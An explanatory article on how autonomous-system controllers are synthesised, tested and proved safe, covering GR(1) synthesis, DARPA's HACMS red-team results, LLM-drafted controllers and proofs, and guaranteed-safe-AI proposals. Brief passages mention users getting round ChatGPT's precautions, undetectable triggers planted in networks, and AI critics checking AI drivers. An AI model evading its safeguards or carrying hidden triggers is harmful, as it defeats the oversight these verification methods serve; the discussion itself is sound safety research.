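# Automating the Development and Verification of Autonomous Systems: Speed and Evidence of Safety

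## What is being automated, and what counts as evidence of safety

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out its own actions in a changing environment, without a human deciding each step. Driverless cars are the best-known example, and others include drones that inspect mines, underwater vehicles that follow pipelines and robots that help people at home. A factory arm working in a closed cell does not qualify, however sophisticated its software, because its builders control the surroundings tightly enough to predict everything the arm will do. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) call such machines automated rather than autonomous.

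The safety of autonomous systems is hard to show. Nobody can list in advance every situation a car will meet, so nobody can test them all. Engineers now use software for much of the work of developing these systems, including writing controllers, searching for failures in simulated traffic and constructing mathematical proofs. Does this shorten development and still produce evidence that a sceptical outsider should accept? And how far can we rely on one automatic tool to check what another has made?

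### How an autonomous system is built

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the pipeline that most driverless cars used for more than two decades. Cameras, radar and laser scanners (lidar) collect data, and localisation matches the data to a map to locate the car. Perception identifies objects in the data and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds, planning picks a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. People can read the output that each stage passes to the next, such as a box around a pedestrian, so when the car makes an error, engineers can trace the fault to a stage and repair that stage alone.

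The drawback is that engineers must keep adding rules for rare situations. Information also gets lost between stages. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a detector can score well on its own measure and still miss what the planner needed. Engineers have therefore moved to end-to-end learning, in which they train the whole chain together on the final driving behaviour. In 2024 Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single neural network. Training usually has two phases. The network first learns to copy human driving from fleet recordings. Reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical reward) then improves it on rare and dangerous situations, many of them synthetic. Many systems labelled "end-to-end" still contain maps and object lists, which the network learns in order to support planning.

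*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes one large model that is trained end to end but still outputs readable objects and road layouts. A separate onboard layer, which also uses AI, checks each path the model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Waymo says it added this layer because people cannot easily see how a network that turns pixels directly into steering reaches a decision.

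This matters for safety because it determines what can be inspected. People and tools can read explicit rules and logical statements in a way that nobody can read a neural network. Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, therefore advises keeping high-level decisions in explicit rules where safety is at stake and confining learned components to tasks such as recognising images. Commercial self-driving systems, by contrast, largely use learned components for high-level decisions too.

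### How engineers have traditionally shown safety

The usual process starts with hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could hurt someone and estimate how likely and severe each would be. If a risk is too high, they write a requirement to reduce it. Programmers then write code to meet the requirements, colleagues review the code, and testers check that it meets each requirement.

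*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) includes a case study of a mine-inspection drone that followed this approach. Satellite positioning does not work underground, and the hazards ranged from flying too close to a wall to starting a fire or an explosion. The project therefore focused on the drone's ability to retrace its path and land safely after a failure such as a lost signal. The evidence came from laboratory experiments and a simulated mine.

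Checking a system can mean verification or validation. Verification means showing that the system meets its specification, the precise statement of what it must and must not do. Validation means showing that the specification, and any model of the world that engineers relied on, fit the real need and the real world. NASA's engineering handbook expresses verification as the question "Was the end product realized right?" and validation as "Was the right end product realized?" The handbook allows four methods of verification: test, analysis (which includes simulation), inspection and demonstration. A system can meet its specification perfectly and still fail validation, and much of the argument over automation depends on that possibility.

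The results go into an assurance case. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) repeats a standard definition of an assurance case as an "auditable artifact that provides a convincing and sound argument for a claim". Engineers call it a safety case when the claim concerns safety. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles, and these rules take a safety-case approach (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

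*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before releasing new software. Each criterion has explicit pass-or-fail checks. In simulated conflicts started by other road users, the software has to perform at least as well as a reference driver, such as a model of a sober, attentive driver. Analysts also predict collisions per million miles, by severity, and compare them with an adjusted human rate. Other criteria cover cybersecurity, traffic rules, blocked traffic and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. No single method is enough, in the authors' view, and nobody can yet combine the results into one risk figure, so people have to weigh them together. The paper doesn't give the pass marks, so an outsider can use it to judge how the process is structured but not how strict it is.

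### A car that has to stop

One small example illustrates most of the ideas above. A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second, and its software decides every 0.1 s whether to carry on or brake. A car travelling at speed v with deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, which here is 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m.

Braking at 40 m is too late, however, because the software checks the gap only ten times a second and the car covers up to 2 m between checks. If the gap is 41 m and the software doesn't brake, the gap could be 39 m at the next check, and the car needs 40 m to stop. The safe rule is to brake as soon as the gap is below 42 m.

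| Number | Belongs to | What it means | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 0 by gap 0 | Specification | The car must have stopped by the time it reaches the obstacle | People actually need a metre of clearance |
| 20 m/s | Specification | The approach speed that the claim covers | Someone drives the car faster |
| 5 m/s² | Model | How hard the brakes slow the car | Rain, worn tyres, a heavy load |
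| 40 m | Model | Stopping distance, from the two numbers above | An error in either of them |
| 0.1 s | Implementation | Time between decisions | An overloaded onboard computer |
| 42 m | Implementation | The threshold in the code: 40 m plus 2 m | A programmer's slip |

The speed of 20 m/s is part of the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. The model also assumes that the obstacle stays still, the sensors measure the gap exactly, and the brakes act immediately.

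If rain reduces the car's braking to 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop. The software still starts braking between 42 and 40 m from the obstacle, as designed, and the car hits it at 8 to 9 m/s. Verification against the model finds no fault because the code does what the model specifies. The error is the model's assumed deceleration of 5 m/s², which only validation could have caught. Verification is meant to catch coding errors, such as a programmer typing 40 instead of 42.

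### Synthesis, testing and proof

Synthesis is the automatic generation of a controller or program from a specification. For the braking car, a synthesis tool would work backwards from the crash. It would mark every state from which even full braking comes too late (any gap below v²/2b), then every state from which one more step of cruising leads to one of those states, and return the rule "brake below 42 m". If the tool is sound, the controller comes with the claim that no failure is possible in this model. A language model might write the same line of code from a request in English, but that code would come with no such claim until a person or a tool had checked it.

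Automated testing looks for failures by running the system, usually in simulation. Suppose the code contains the slip, and the car brakes only once the gap is 40 m or less. Tests that start 100, 80 and 60 m from the obstacle all pass, because the car covers 2 m per decision, lands on exactly 40 m and stops just in time. A test from 101 m fails because the car brakes at 39 m and hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s. A person picking round numbers could miss this for a long time, whereas a program trying uneven distances would find it almost at once. Engineers call such a search falsification. If it finds no failure, the strength of that evidence depends on which cases it tested.

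Random sampling supports a stronger claim, that failures are rarer than some probability p. If n independent runs all succeed, and the tester drew them from the conditions the real car will meet, then with 95% confidence the chance of failure per run is below roughly 3/n. Three thousand clean runs therefore put it below one in a thousand. Leahy and colleagues give as a sample requirement fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight motorway driving. Showing this on the road would take about three million hours without an accident, or a thousand unverified cars driving day and night for four months. Simulation avoids the danger, but it again relies on a model, and the simulated conditions may not resemble the real ones.

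Proof is meant to cover every case at once. Model checking explores all the states that a model can reach, while theorem proving derives the result by logical steps. For the braking car, the proof rests on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Here the invariant is that the gap is never smaller than the stopping distance, v²/2b. It holds at the start because the car is at least 40 m away. The car cruises only when the gap is at least 42 m, and each cruising step uses 2 m, which leaves at least 40 m. During braking, the gap and v²/2b shrink by equal amounts, so when the gap reaches zero, v²/2b must also be zero and the car has stopped. The proof therefore covers every starting distance of at least 40 m, including those that nobody tested, such as 101 m. However, it shows only that no failure is possible in this model. If rain reduces the real car's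 braking below b, the proof is still valid, but the car may not stop in time.

These claims cannot be ranked with proof at the top. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, identifies a weak point in each kind of evidence: formal proof depends on the fidelity of the model, statistics on the sampling, and controlled tests on the coverage of scenarios. It adds records from real operation, but warns that an absence of harm may reflect limited exposure, cautious use or luck. Luck is a poor explanation for Waymo's record, the largest there is. In well over 100 million driverless miles, Waymo reported fewer than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. That supports a "rarer than p" claim for the software and cities that produced those miles. The next release is a different system, so its makers need evidence for it before it drives.

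### Why the checking has become urgent

AI now writes code faster than people can check it. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that verification has become "the new rate-limiting activity" in software development because AI-written code is often correct in form but wrong in meaning. The paper does not measure this, but *Broken by Default* (2026) measures one kind of fault, security holes. The study used Z3, a program that determines whether any input can satisfy a set of logical conditions, to prove which flaws in AI-written code an attacker could exploit. Six industry checking tools together missed 97.8% of the proven flaws. Telling the models to write secure code lowered the average rate of vulnerable output by only 4 percentage points, to 60.8%. Yet when asked to review, the same models recognised 70 of 89 of their own proven flaws. Braking software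 fails differently from a web server, so these percentages do not apply to autonomous systems, but it is plausible that their code can also pass the customary tools and still be wrong.

Evidence also goes out of date. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) observes that current practice does not automatically rerun the proofs behind an assurance case when robot software changes. The case may then describe an outdated version. Companies that frequently update their software have little choice but to automate the checking too. At Waymo, an AI "Critic" looks for bad driving across millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of simulated ones, more than human staff could review. Waymo trains its Driver on improved behaviour, tests the result in the Simulator, and uses the Critic to confirm the fix before the company's safety review. The company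 presents the Critic as a guard against the Driver "grading its own homework", but the Driver, Simulator and Critic all derive from the same underlying model, so a blind spot in that model could appear in all three.

Opinions on what to do fall into five groups. Some engineers want to generate controllers from their specifications, so that the result is correct by construction. Others rely on machine-written proofs, an approach that the British research agency ARIA funds through its Safeguarded AI programme. A third group trusts automated testing in simulation, and a fourth leaves the main controller unverified and uses a simpler, verified one to monitor it while it runs. Sceptics hold that none of these tools replaces engineering judgement. The groups disagree about whether a machine can write the specification, whether results about a model hold for the real vehicle, whether one automated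 tool can be trusted to check another, and whether automation has in practice shortened the time it takes to produce an approved system.

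## The case for generating controllers from their specifications

Supporters of synthesis want to compute a controller's code from its specification instead of writing the code by hand and then checking that it meets the specification. If the synthesis algorithm is correct, every controller it returns meets the specification, so there is no need to verify each one separately. In *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, Pnueli (2006) asked, "Why verify, if we can automatically synthesize a program which is correct by construction?" Amir Pnueli had earlier brought temporal logic, the usual language for such specifications, into computer science. Synthesis still leaves the need for validation, which checks whether the specification describes what the system should do.

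### Synthesis as a game

In 1957, the logician Alonzo Church posed the problem of constructing a circuit that satisfies a requirement written in logic, or determining that "there is no such circuit" (quoted in Thomas, 2008, *Optimizing Winning Strategies in Regular Infinite Games*). The circuit receives its inputs one at a time and must produce an output for each before receiving the next. Büchi and Landweber solved the problem in 1969 (*History-Deterministic Parity Automata*, 2025).

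Their solution treats synthesis as a game between two players. The environment picks the inputs, and the controller picks the outputs and wins if the resulting sequence satisfies the specification. A strategy that wins whatever the environment does is the controller. Real roads and weather are not hostile, but a controller that can beat a hostile environment can also handle every milder one. Some methods from the early 1980s looked only for a sequence of events that satisfied the specification. Pnueli notes that the resulting designs work only if the environment fully cooperates. For example, a car built that way might avoid the obstacle only when the road was dry.

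A coarser version of the braking car shows how a tool solves such a game. The car's speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step the controller raises the speed by one, holds it or brakes. If it brakes, the environment chooses whether the speed falls by one (a wet road) or two (a dry road), though never below zero. The distance to the obstacle then falls by the new speed and must stay at least 1.

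The algorithm starts with every state in which the distance is at least 1. It then repeatedly removes any state from which no action is sure to keep the car inside the remaining set.

In the first round, speed 2 at distance 1 is lost. Braking on a wet road leaves speed 1, which takes the car to distance 0, and no other action does better. Speed 3 is lost at distances 1 and 2, because braking on a wet road leaves speed 2.

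The first round keeps speed 3 at distance 3, because wet braking takes the car to speed 2 at distance 1, which isn't yet a crash. But the first round removes speed 2 at distance 1, so the second round removes speed 3 at distance 3. A third round removes nothing more, so the algorithm stops.

| Speed | Minimum safe distance at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | Distance needed to travel at this speed in the next step |
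|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The last column defines the controller. A car that travels at speed 3 for one more step uses 3 cells and must have at least 4 left, so it needs 7. If holding speed or accelerating would break the limit in that column, the car brakes. Any action within the limits is allowed, so an engineer can choose a brisk or a gentle ride without affecting safety.

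The set of surviving states is also an invariant, like the one in the earlier proof about the braking car. Anyone who distrusts the algorithm can check, for each state in the set, that the prescribed action never leads out of the set. This check is much easier than finding the set.

### Why synthesis looked hopeless, and what rescued it

A car that never moves wins the braking game, so a useful specification must require progress as well as safety. Engineers usually write both requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators for time to ordinary logic. G p means that p holds at every step, F p means that p holds now or at some later step, X p means that p holds at the next step, and p U q means that p holds until q does. The braking game's rule is G(distance ≥ 1). For a delivery robot, GF(delivered) means that there is always another delivery to come.

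In 1989 Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed that any method of synthesis from LTL takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The standard method first translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads a sequence of events and accepts it if the formula holds. For a formula of length n, this automaton can need about 2^n states, and its steps may depend on guesses about the future, for instance that a certain request will be the last. A controller can't rely on such guesses, so a second translation produces an automaton that keeps track of all the guesses that are still possible. This can increase the number of states exponentially again, to roughly 2^(2^n), which is about four billion for n = 5 and a 309-digit number for n = 10. According to *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011), Pnueli and Rosner's result led people to regard synthesis as "hopelessly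 intractable" and discouraged many practitioners from trying it.

Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar found a way round this in 2006 by restricting what the engineer may write. Their fragment of LTL, Generalized Reactivity of rank 1 or GR(1), splits a specification into assumptions about the environment and guarantees by the system. Each side can have starting conditions and step-by-step rules, and the goals take the form

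(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ).

In words, if every assumption p comes true again and again, every guarantee q must too. For example, if the lift keeps arriving, the robot must keep delivering.

The algorithm has three nested loops. The outermost shrinks the set of states from which the system can keep meeting all its goals forever, just as the safe set shrank in the braking game. The middle loop grows the set of states from which the system can force the next goal. The innermost handles stretches in which the environment violates one of its assumptions, since the system is then not required to meet its goals. For a model with N states, the number of operations grows as m × n × N², where each operation handles a whole set of states at once.

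According to *Spectra* (2019), a paper on a specification language built around GR(1), this fragment of LTL covers most of the well-known patterns in which people write LTL requirements, so engineers can still express many of their requirements under the restriction. GR(1) is still a common compromise. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026), for example, uses only GR(1) because full LTL requires more computation.

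Bloem and colleagues tried the method on an industrial design, the arbiter of a widely used chip bus, AMBA. The arbiter decides which of several components, called masters, may use the shared wires next. The specification had four assumptions and eleven guarantees. Synthesis took a few seconds for two masters, about an hour and a half for ten and 21 hours for twelve. The generated circuit for ten masters was about a hundred times larger than one designed by hand, and the hand-made design hardly grew as masters were added. But the specification was short enough that helpdesk staff at the chip designer ARM found errors in a draft of it. Other groups used the same algorithm for robots, including simulated and physical controllers that combine its decisions with continuous steering. One application was a car that searches for a parking space.

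### When no controller exists

Synthesis can also show that a specification is "unrealizable", meaning that no controller can meet it under the stated assumptions. Suppose the environment in the braking game could also choose that braking has no effect. Each round would then remove another cell of distance at every speed above zero, until only the stationary car was left on a road of any finite length. If the specification has the car start in motion, it is unrealizable. More programming won't fix this, so the engineer has to limit how badly the brakes can fail, add a second means of stopping, or drop the requirement.

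Pnueli gives a less obvious case, an arbiter with two clients. It must never serve both at once, and each client's grant must repeatedly return to matching its request. The algorithm reports that no design satisfies both requirements, because one client may take the resource and never release it, leaving the other to wait forever. Once the specification assumes that clients eventually release what they hold, the tool produces a working arbiter. A specification can also fail because it requires knowledge of the future, such as an output that has to match an input before the input arrives.

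A programmer could have written code for the original arbiter by hand, tested it with well-behaved clients and discovered the problem only in use. Synthesis exposes such problems earlier, so it is useful even to people who throw the generated code away. Bloem and colleagues found that mistakes in a specification showed up immediately, either as unrealizability or as nonsensical behaviour, but that tracing the cause was "not at all easy". They mention tools that can help by extracting a small conflicting part of the specification.

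Adding assumptions also carries a risk, because under the basic GR(1) method the system can behave arbitrarily once the environment violates one. For example, the braking controller doesn't have to meet its guarantees on ice, where braking may do nothing. Later algorithms are designed to produce reasonable behaviour in such cases, but engineers have to request it.

### Generated code on real aircraft: HACMS

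The arbiter was a circuit on a chip, but supporters of generated code can also point to evidence from vehicles. HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, aimed to stop remote attackers from taking over vehicles by exploiting programming errors. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) comes partly from the funder, but the main evidence came from a Red Team of professional attackers whose job was to break the vehicles.

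The Red Team began with six weeks of full access to the original vehicles, including source code and documents, and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They connected to one of them, a commercial quadcopter, in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves.

Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software. The company Galois designed Ivory, a language for writing flight code. Its compiler generates C code that is free of memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, which attackers often exploit. Galois limited what Ivory can express to make its programs easier to analyse. A companion language, Tower, describes the separate tasks on board and the connections between them. Tower's compiler uses this description to generate the C code that links the tasks. It also generates a model of the whole architecture, which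 other tools can use to prove properties of it.

After 16 months the new quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and most of the functions of the old one, including about 80% of its satellite waypoint navigation. The team proved that the software was memory-safe, that it would discard every unauthenticated or malformed message, and that every valid message reaching the aircraft would eventually reach the motor controller. The Red Team had another six weeks to attack the new quadcopter, again with all the source code, and could not break in.

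The next version included software that nobody had verified, because manufacturers can rarely replace all their software. One of its two computers ran seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness. The proof took several times as long to produce as the kernel. The kernel kept the security-critical code in a separate partition from Linux and a camera application. Boeing arranged the software of its Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots, in a similar way.

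This time the Red Team had administrator rights inside the Linux partition from the start. In six weeks they could not break out of it or disturb the flight of either aircraft. During one quadcopter flight, an attack they launched from on board destroyed the camera application but left every flight-critical function working. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

In the last phase, the team replaced the outer loops of the helicopter's control laws with Ivory-generated code. They also added a geofence, a monitor that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area, and proved it functionally correct. Malware could not take the helicopter out of that area, whether a maintenance worker loaded it or it came preinstalled on a camera.

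HACMS supports a narrower claim than Pnueli's. People still wrote the flight controller, in Ivory, and the compiler ruled out one class of errors but did not establish that the controller flew correctly. If someone wrote the braking software in Ivory and typed 40 instead of 42, it would compile to memory-safe C and the vehicle would still hit the obstacle. The geofence had a stronger proof, but it was only one module, and Linux and the camera application were left unverified by design. The programme assumed that the hardware was correct, did not ask the Red Team to try attacks that required physical access, and did not claim that messages would get through radio jamming. Within those limits the evidence is good. The Red Team, working with the source code, compromised every vehicle before the work and neither aircraft after it, and the generated code flew a full-size helicopter.

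### A language model drafts and a solver decides

One obstacle to synthesis has always been that few engineers can write the necessary mathematics. Since 2025, several groups have used language models to write it and tried to keep the guarantee by using a conventional tool for the final check.

*From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates controllers from specifications for classical feedback control. The H-infinity norm of a system is the largest factor by which it can amplify a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, into unwanted motion. The paper's system, S2C, uses the language model GPT-5 to turn a request for "fast settling time" and "good disturbance rejection" into target numbers. A solver then looks for a controller u = Kx, where x is the machine's state, u is the command and K is the table of numbers the solver must find.

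The solver looks for K together with a certificate, a matrix P that defines an energy-like quantity. If this quantity always shrinks fast enough when nothing disturbs the machine, the machine is stable. This proof does not depend on the language model being right about control theory. The conditions are hard to solve directly because they contain the product of the two unknowns, K and P. Substituting Y = KP makes them linear in P and Y, so standard software can solve them efficiently. The controller is then K = YP⁻¹. For the machine to settle to within 2% in T seconds, disturbances must die away at a rate of at least 3.9/T, because e^(−3.9) is about 0.02.

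S2C stabilised all 14 benchmark systems in the group's tests, including simplified aircraft, helicopters and a reactor. Running the solver once, without the loop of testing and revision, stabilised 57% of them. All the models were linear, had two to four state variables and left out the limits of real actuators.

The success rate also needs care because, when the solver finds no solution, the language model relaxes the targets and tries again. The resulting certificate is valid, but it may be for an easier specification than the user's. In one showcase the user asked for overshoot (how far the response swings past its target) below 10%. S2C reduced it from 94% to 34% over six rounds and then stopped. It met the settling time, at 15.9 seconds against 16, and certified a disturbance bound of 18 against a permitted 20. The solver's conditions don't cover overshoot, so S2C only measured it in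 simulation. A traditional tool would report that a specification is infeasible and let the engineer decide which targets to relax. Because S2C relaxes them automatically, the engineer has to compare the final specification with the original request to see what changed.

In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) seek a single planning program that solves every problem of a given type. In one domain, a worker walks down a one-way path, picks up spanners that each work only once, and must tighten all the nuts at the end. GPT-5.6-Sol writes the planner in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. It must then prove a theorem, fixed in advance, that from every valid starting state the planner returns a sequence of actions that can be carried out and reaches the goal. Lean's kernel, a small program inside Lean, accepts or rejects the proof.

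This worked in 12 of 13 standard domains and took between 9 and 54 minutes for each. In seven domains, the model wrote the whole proof at once. In the other five, the model's first response was that the proof was too complex, but it succeeded after the researchers let it sketch the argument and repair it lemma by lemma. It never completed a proof for the thirteenth domain, Transport, although the planner for that domain solved every easy and medium test problem. Earlier automatic methods had worked only in simple or restricted cases.

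People still did much of the work. They wrote the conditions that define a valid problem and supplied useful invariants, and the strategies came from an earlier project in which most of them had already been shown by hand to be complete. The planning problems also have no opponent, unlike Church's game. A spanner's location always matches the model, and every action has exactly its listed effect. The theorem covers infinitely many starting states, but not conditions missing from the model, such as wet roads.

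Other groups check the controller with a test suite, which cannot guarantee that it meets its specification. In *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller* (Tripathi, Akbarian Bafghi and Raissi, 2026), language models wrote a program that steers a small wheeled robot past fixed obstacles to a goal. Whenever the program failed a test, a second model edited the code or improved the instructions, and the cycle repeated up to 20 times. On a two-dimensional map, 45% of the candidate programs from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every test, compared with 14% of those from the older GPT-4o. All five runs of every model eventually produced a passing program, within five iterations for GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 and within 15 for GPT-4o. In Webots, a three-dimensional physics simulator, every model produced a passing program within nine iterations.

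Tripathi and colleagues call the result verified and ready to deploy, which is too strong. A pass means only that the robot reached the goal without a collision in the situations tested, where obstacles never move. In Webots, the controller was also instructed to read the robot's exact position from the simulator, which a real robot cannot do. Newer models would probably pass these tests sooner, but the tests would still cover only the same situations.

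### What synthesis cannot yet reach

Even GR(1) synthesis is fast only relative to the number of states, and that number grows very quickly. The braking game with 20 cells of road has 4 × 20 = 80 states. If every other road user also needs 80 states, ten road users together have 80^10, about 10^19. Tools avoid listing the states by storing whole sets in compressed form, but *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) points out that a single operation on such sets doesn't take constant time. In the AMBA study, most of the 21 hours went on keeping the compressed sets small. *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024) extends the method to specifications with a few requirements outside GR(1), and other methods limit the size of the controller they look for. These methods help, but they are still far from handling dense city traffic. In 2006 Pnueli himself proposed synthesis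 only for small blocks whose speed and size aren't critical, and for finding out whether a specification is realizable.

Perception is a harder problem, since faster algorithms won't solve it. A synthesis tool takes inputs such as "distance to obstacle" as given. In a driverless car, they come from a neural network that processes camera images, and nobody has a mathematical definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels from which to synthesise a replacement. If the network's error had a known limit, the game could include it. For example, if the network never overstated the distance by more than one cell, raising the thresholds for speeds 1, 2 and 3 from 2, 4 and 7 to 3, 5 and 8 would keep the car safe. But a network that sometimes misses a pedestrian altogether has no such limit, and if the environment may hide any obstacle for any length of time, the specification is unrealizable for a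 moving car. HACMS had put its vision software in the unverified partition. Some engineers now use synthesis for the smaller job of generating a shield, which corrects a learned controller when its next action would leave the safe set, though the shield also needs the obstacles' positions as input.

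## The case for machine-written proofs

Supporters of machine-written proofs will accept a controller from any source, whether a programmer, a language model or a training run, as long as there is a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. A synthesis tool, by contrast, has to produce the controller itself. Proving existing controllers correct suits the way companies now build autonomous systems, because much of the code is already written and companies won't regenerate it from a logical specification.

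Cost has always been the obstacle to proving software correct. Kleppmann (2025) reports in *Prediction* that seL4, the operating-system kernel that HACMS used, had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009. Its proof ran to 200,000 lines and took 20 person-years, or about half a day of work for every line of C. He argues that for most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them. He expected AI to make the proofs cheaper than the bugs, and several projects from late 2026 show that this is starting to happen for ordinary software. Proofs about vehicles are harder because they need a mathematical description of the road as well as of the code.

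### Finding a proof and checking one

It may take a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051. Checking that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication, whether they came from a mathematician or a lucky guess.

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq rely on the same imbalance. Their kernels accept a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic, so a language model that invents a false lemma only wastes computing time. The model therefore stays outside the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a verified result to hold. By contrast, when an AI reviews code and declares it safe, its mistakes directly affect the verdict.

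AI has quickly become better at finding proofs. The software company Galois found in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a human "project manager". Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that by September 2026, Claude had worked largely autonomously for 11 days and produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians took months to check Andrew Wiles's original 129-page proof.

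Nobody has to read the 13 million lines, because the kernel checks the proof. A person does have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions behind it, since the kernel would also accept a valid proof of something else. Fermat's claim can be stated in one line, but specifying what it means for a car to be safe takes more. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about. He considers this progress because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand.

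### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) applies the idea to AI systems that act in the world. The paper calls a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides auditable evidence that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

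For the braking car, the world model consists of the equations of motion and the braking rate. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every effect that matters for safety and to err on the side of caution where engineers are unsure. A cautious model would allow the brakes to slow the car by anything from 4 to 6 m/s every second, instead of exactly 5. The proof must then work for the weakest brakes, so the threshold rises from 42 m to 52 m. On most days the car brakes earlier than it needs to, but the guarantee now holds in the rain, where the original version failed.

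The definition allows the guarantee to be a proof of perfect safety, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that converges with more computation.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests because testers can always miss something. OpenAI had people evaluate ChatGPT for months, and users got round its precautions within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a trigger in a network and make it cryptographically hard to detect. As an example of good test evidence, they describe a car that drives a million miles without intervention, and conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. This conclusion is too generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without any. They rightly add that the inference may no longer hold if human drivers become more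 aggressive around driverless cars.

A proof can stop applying for the same reason, because its world model also contains assumptions about other drivers. But these assumptions are written down, while the similar assumptions behind a clean test record are not. An engineer who reads "no vehicle ahead brakes harder than 8 m/s²" can look for traffic data that contradict it, or install a monitor that raises an alarm when a vehicle ahead brakes harder than that.

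Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison shows how much a good theory can improve safety. But steel and stone behave the same way every time, and nobody has a comparable theory for predicting what cyclists will do.

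ARIA has made the largest public attempt to put the programme into practice. In its original thesis, from early 2024, ARIA aimed to show that AI could be economically useful under mathematical safety guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". The second version, from May 2026, drops that aim, and the programme's director, Ammann, gives two reasons in *Safeguarded AI*. Frontier AI improved faster than ARIA had expected, so the agency moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to building tools for them, presumably because general models no longer needed special training. Timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient.

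The new plan is to build an open-source toolkit that lets large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs together. It includes a database that can refuse an entry unless a valid proof comes with it. The first applications are in cybersecurity, although the thesis also lists energy grids and other physical systems. The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proof search grows, so part of the programme studies how people can inspect them. The plan has not yet been shown to work. The retreat from the gatekeeper has little bearing on the mathematics, but it does mean that no government has yet agreed to require the proofs, even if the tools work.

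### A general proof for the braking car

The earlier proof about the braking car used particular numbers. The general version needs only school algebra, and it shows what a machine has to find and what it has to check.

Let d be the gap to the obstacle, v the speed, b the braking rate and T the time between decisions. The software follows one rule. The car may keep its speed for another cycle only if

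d − vT ≥ v²/2b,

and otherwise it brakes. The claim is the earlier invariant, d ≥ v²/2b, now for any numbers.

A usable invariant must exclude both crashes and every state from which a crash is already unavoidable. The condition d ≥ 0 is close to what people want to prove, but it excludes only the crashes. A car 1 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s satisfies d ≥ 0 and is about to crash, so the condition can be true before a step and false after it. Finding a usable invariant is the creative part of the proof, and the rest is checking.

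The table shows what happens t seconds into a cycle.

| Action | Speed | Gap | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | v | d − vt | v²/2b |
| Brake | v − bt | d − vt + bt²/2 | v²/2b − vt + bt²/2 |

Suppose the invariant holds at the start of the cycle. If the car keeps its speed, the gap shrinks and the stopping distance stays the same. Since t is at most T, the gap is still at least d − vT, and the rule lets the car keep its speed only if d − vT is at least v²/2b. The invariant therefore holds throughout the cycle.

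If the car brakes, its new stopping distance is (v − bt)²/2b, which expands to the expression in the last cell. The gap and the stopping distance both change by −vt + bt²/2, so their difference stays the same and the invariant still holds. If the car comes to rest partway through the cycle, neither quantity changes after that.

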